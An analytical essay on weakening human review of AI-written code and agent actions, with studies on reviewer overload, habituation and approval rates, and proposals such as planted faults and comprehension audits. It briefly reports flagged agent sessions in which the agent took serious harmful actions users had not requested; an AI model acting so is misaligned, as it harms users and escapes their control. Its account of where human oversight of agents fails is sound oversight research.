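When the number of changes is growing, the share of reversals can understate how often engineers eventually reverse a change, because a reversal this month undoes a change from an earlier month, when there were fewer changes. Tripling in just over a year means growth of about 9% a month, if it is steady. At that rate, if engineers take three months to reverse a faulty change, the share of reversals would look flat even if the share of changes they eventually reverse had risen by more than a quarter. Engineers also reverse only the faults they notice, and they now read less of the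 code.

This evidence comes from one company, which paid for AI tools without usage limits and had many new projects. Review may have changed less at firms where output grew more slowly.

### Public projects

Researchers who study public GitHub projects disagree about whether people neglect AI-written changes, partly because they count different things. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had proposed to projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had only AI reviews, and 16% had a review in which a person took part.

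In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agents with human programmers, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent-written changes and 30.8% of human-written ones. The researchers had to count silent approvals as no review. The counts imply a rate of about 10% in the other projects, so the low overall figure mostly reflects the kind of project. But the content of the comments did differ. About 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

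Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, counted only changes that projects had accepted, and found the opposite trend to the company's. The share of agent-written changes accepted without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written changes by early 2026. The rate for human-written changes stayed at about 14%.

But the comparison depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. A developer who gave an agent a mistaken instruction is less likely than someone else to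 notice the mistake in the result.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined AI research code from 224 organisations up to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared in results weighted by contributor. For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

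The number of human comments per thousand lines fell much further. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and 46% for the rest, which probably include some AI-written code that left no trace. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Multiplying these figures suggests that the total number of comments stayed level or rose by up to a third, though this estimate is rough because the figures cover different groups. The company's reviewers also commented about as much per person as before, but had far more code to cover.

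*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 individual reviewers, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written changes over seven months. They approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

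Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely as before. They also found that approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell during the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates in 2025, and nobody measured the quality of their code. Better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers comment on problems. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) describes a similar rise in approvals, but it uses the same set of code changes, so it adds little independent support.

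The rising approval rates don't contradict the falling share of unreviewed changes. More changes can get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

### How users supervise a coding agent

Developers who work with an agent directly can approve its actions one by one, or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how this changes with experience in Claude Code, the company's own product. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users.

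Anthropic interprets this as a change of method: experienced users stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but the figures aren't enough to confirm it. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who still use a product after 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Watching for trouble also misses errors that show no visible sign.

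People seem to look harder at plans than at individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of action requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

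An approval rate of 97% does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 98% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. A more useful measure is how often people stop dangerous requests, but that can't be measured from ordinary usage records.

### Running out of time

The simplest reason for weaker checking is arithmetic. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for proper review as

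*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items that arrive in a period, *L* is the time a proper review of one item takes, and *C* is the time reviewers have. Once *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers have to skip items or spend less time on each. Evidence from patent offices shows what less time does. When examiners' promotions cut the hours allowed per application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and on average those patents were less likely to be valid.

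The people in charge may not notice the decline. Suppose output in Job 2 (invented) triples to 600 changes a month and the fault rate stays at 2%, but reviewers only have time for 200 careful reviews. They spread that time over all 600 changes, and their detection rate falls in proportion to the time spent on each change.

| | 200 changes a month | 600 changes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 4 | 12 |
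| Detection rate | 60% | 20% |
| Faults that reviewers find | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Faults that reviewers miss | 1.6 | 9.6 |

A manager who counts the faults found in review sees no change, although six times as many are getting through.

If reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays a shortage by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Naito therefore argues for slowing the growth of work entering review, for example by capping submissions. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has fitted the formula to data from a real reviewing organisation.

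### Trusting a tool that is usually right

Giving people more time to check would not solve the problem if they stop using that time. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so a firm may get worse results from pairing a person with a better tool. *Human-AI collaboration*, by Collins, summarises an experiment in which recruiters used CVs to judge applicants' mathematical ability, which an international skills test had already measured. Recruiters with high-quality AI advice did worse than those with lower-quality advice. The recruiters with better advice spent less time on each CV, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve, while those with the weaker tool stayed more critical and got better at using it.

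This matters most when the person knows something the AI system doesn't. If the system is much better than the person at every part of the task, following it may be the best policy, but then the person adds nothing as a check.

An automatic first check can have the same effect. Matthias Fahn and Jin Li write that people scrutinise work less once an algorithm has checked it, although they don't name the study behind the claim. In the company that doubled its output, an AI tool reviewed 84% of changes by the end, so human reviewers may have checked less carefully for this reason as well as for lack of time. The company's records don't distinguish between the two reasons. A firm can reduce this risk by having reviewers record their verdict before they see the tool's.

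Fahn and Li also point out that polish used to be some evidence of effort. AI now produces fluent text with almost no human effort, so a neat report no longer shows that anyone wrote it carefully. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund the government part of its fee for a 237-page report with apparent AI errors, including citations of nonexistent papers.

A firm could pay people to stay alert, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School find that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI system becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

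Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose a careful review costs the reviewer $10 in effort, and the firm can't see whether the reviewer was careful, so it pays a bonus for every change that turns out to have no fault. If 2% of changes are faulty and a careful review catches 60% of those, reviewing carefully raises the chance of earning the bonus by 1.2 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $833 to justify the effort. If the agent improves until only 0.2% of changes are faulty, the bonus has to be at least $8,333, and the firm pays it on nearly every change.

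Paying reviewers only for the faults they find would cost far less. But at a 0.2% fault rate, someone reviewing 200 changes a month would earn a bonus about once every four months, which is a weak daily incentive. In ordinary work, that fault rate is far below break-even, so the firm should stop reviewing. The weak incentive is a serious problem only where a rare miss is so expensive that checking is still worthwhile.

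### Missing what rarely happens

Anthropic tested how well people catch a rare danger. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

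The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect that people who click through many requests quickly are less attentive from the start. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Still, these objections don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

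The testers also added little to the automatic check. The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

Approving a single command differs from reviewing code, and people who reject 39% of plans are clearly reading them. The experiment's evidence is strongest for long runs of small, similar requests that are almost always safe.

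### Planting errors to measure detection

A firm can use the same method on its own reviewers. It takes a real change, adds a known fault, sends it through the normal queue, and blocks it from going live even if the reviewer approves it. The share of planted faults that reviewers catch estimates their detection rate, which all the break-even calculations depend on.

A few planted faults are enough to reveal a large drop in the share of faults reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers in Job 2 (invented) used to catch 60% of faults, and the firm plants ten to find out whether the rate has fallen to 20%. Reviewers who still catch 60% will find three or fewer only about 5% of the time, while reviewers who catch 20% will do so 88% of the time.

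Rereading a random sample of approved changes takes far longer than planting faults to show whether the detection rate has dropped. A drop from 60% to 20% raises the share of faulty changes among those approved from 0.8% to 1.6%. To tell these two shares apart with similar error rates in both directions, an expert would have to reread about 1,000 changes, which is five months of output. At $50 each, that costs about $50,000, compared with $500 for ten planted faults.

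Planted faults also allow an estimate of what reviewers missed:

real faults present ≈ real faults found / share of planted faults found.

If reviewers catch 60% of the planted faults and find 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real faults, and the reviewers missed about eight. Ten planted faults are too few for a reliable estimate. If reviewers catch six of ten, the true detection rate could be between 26% and 88%, and they could have missed between two and 34 real faults. If they catch 60 of 100, the number missed could be between five and 12.

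The formula assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Faults invented quickly are probably easier to find, though a firm can narrow the gap by copying real faults from its own history. Planted faults also can't include kinds that nobody has thought of. Finding those still requires rereading a sample of real work, which takes time.

Planting faults might also keep reviewers alert, because it makes faults less rare. If the firm in the bonus example tells reviewers that one change in 20 contains a planted fault, a careful reviewer will catch a fault about once in every 32 changes, even when only 0.2% of real changes are faulty. The bonus for each catch can then be about $320, and reviewers will earn it several times a month. Anthropic tested each person only once, so its study gives no evidence on whether regular planting keeps detection high.

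### Auditing reviewers and their understanding

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. They tested neither idea. Long runs are weak evidence of carelessness when most work is good. In Job 2, for example, a reviewer who catches 60% of faults and objects to nothing else has a 55% chance of approving 50 changes in a row.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether people understand the work they approve. They have in mind companies such as Anthropic, which reported that by August 2026 its Claude model led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that it did most of each task from a general request while a person supervised. They quote a company report in which one Anthropic employee described days of realising "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

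In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Without AI help, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Every important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can do that reliably. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap in its understanding. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

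Auditors choose some of the work at random to estimate how common failures are. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, if a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits can therefore expose a widespread loss of understanding with modest effort, but to find a rarer one, auditors need to look where they suspect trouble.

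No company has tried the method yet, and its grading standards are untested. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it. Someone can also understand a design well and still overlook a fault in it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment that gives the idea some indirect support. In it, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully.

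A small version would suit Job 3 (invented). Before signing the lease, the manager could ask the employee who accepted the market report to explain, without AI help, where the demand forecast comes from and which claims it depends on. An employee who can't answer probably hasn't checked the report, and the manager would learn this within an hour instead of after 18 months.

### Smaller changes and fewer interruptions

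Reviewers can also check more work in the same time if it is easier to check. In the company that doubled its output, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Agarwal and colleagues report that earlier research on code review links the size and spread of a change to reviewers' workload and the defects they find.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience. Respondents did not reject changes simply because AI wrote them, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence beyond automated tests, and a named person who would look after the code later. These are stated preferences, and the survey did not measure whether changes that meet these conditions contain fewer missed faults.

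Splitting work too finely could make checking worse. Anthropic's testers did worst after dozens of small requests, and its users pushed back far more often on plans. It probably helps to ask people for a few important decisions and to keep each piece of work small enough to read in one sitting. In Job 1 (invented), a person could approve the mapping between old and new accounts, then give a second approval before payments start, instead of approving each of the 16 steps.

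In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster and easier, for example with tools that help people audit AI output. A colleague suggests occasionally taking AI away so people keep their skills. Both ideas are reasonable but still need testing.

### Choosing what may pass unread

When reviewers can't read everything, some work will go unread even if no one decides which. He and his colleagues advise companies to choose in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of code that people no longer read.

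Job 2, an invented example, shows how much the choice matters when output triples. Suppose half of the 600 changes are low-risk (0.5% faulty) and half are high-risk (3.5% faulty), as in the earlier example. Reviewers have time for either 200 careful reviews, which catch 60% of the faults in the changes reviewed, or a quick look at all 600. The table assumes that a quick look catches 30% of faults, because obvious faults are easy to spot.

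| Use of the same reviewing time | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review of 200 changes chosen at random | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Quick look at all 600 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Careful review of 200 high-risk changes | 4.2 | 7.8 |

A reviewer who reads 200 high-risk changes finds 75% more faults than one who reads 200 random changes. Reviewing all 300 high-risk changes would uncover 6.3 faults but take 50% longer.

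The gain depends on sorting the changes correctly, which Meta and Vercel have done with some success, as described earlier. Anthropic's automatic check sorts an agent's actions in a similar way. It lets safe commands through, blocks risky ones, and never approves some kinds, such as sending company secrets outside. In a review of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those using the automatic check contained a serious harmful action the user had not asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose which mode to work in, and a model graded the harm, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

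A rule that a person must be involved guarantees little, because a silent approval after a few seconds would satisfy many such rules. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite a count that found 118 AI policies among the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

A more useful rule specifies which changes someone has to read and requires a record of who read them. The firm in Job 2 can then compare read and unread changes when faults surface months later. If the fault rate among unread changes exceeds the 1.67% break-even rate, the firm should move some of them back to human review.
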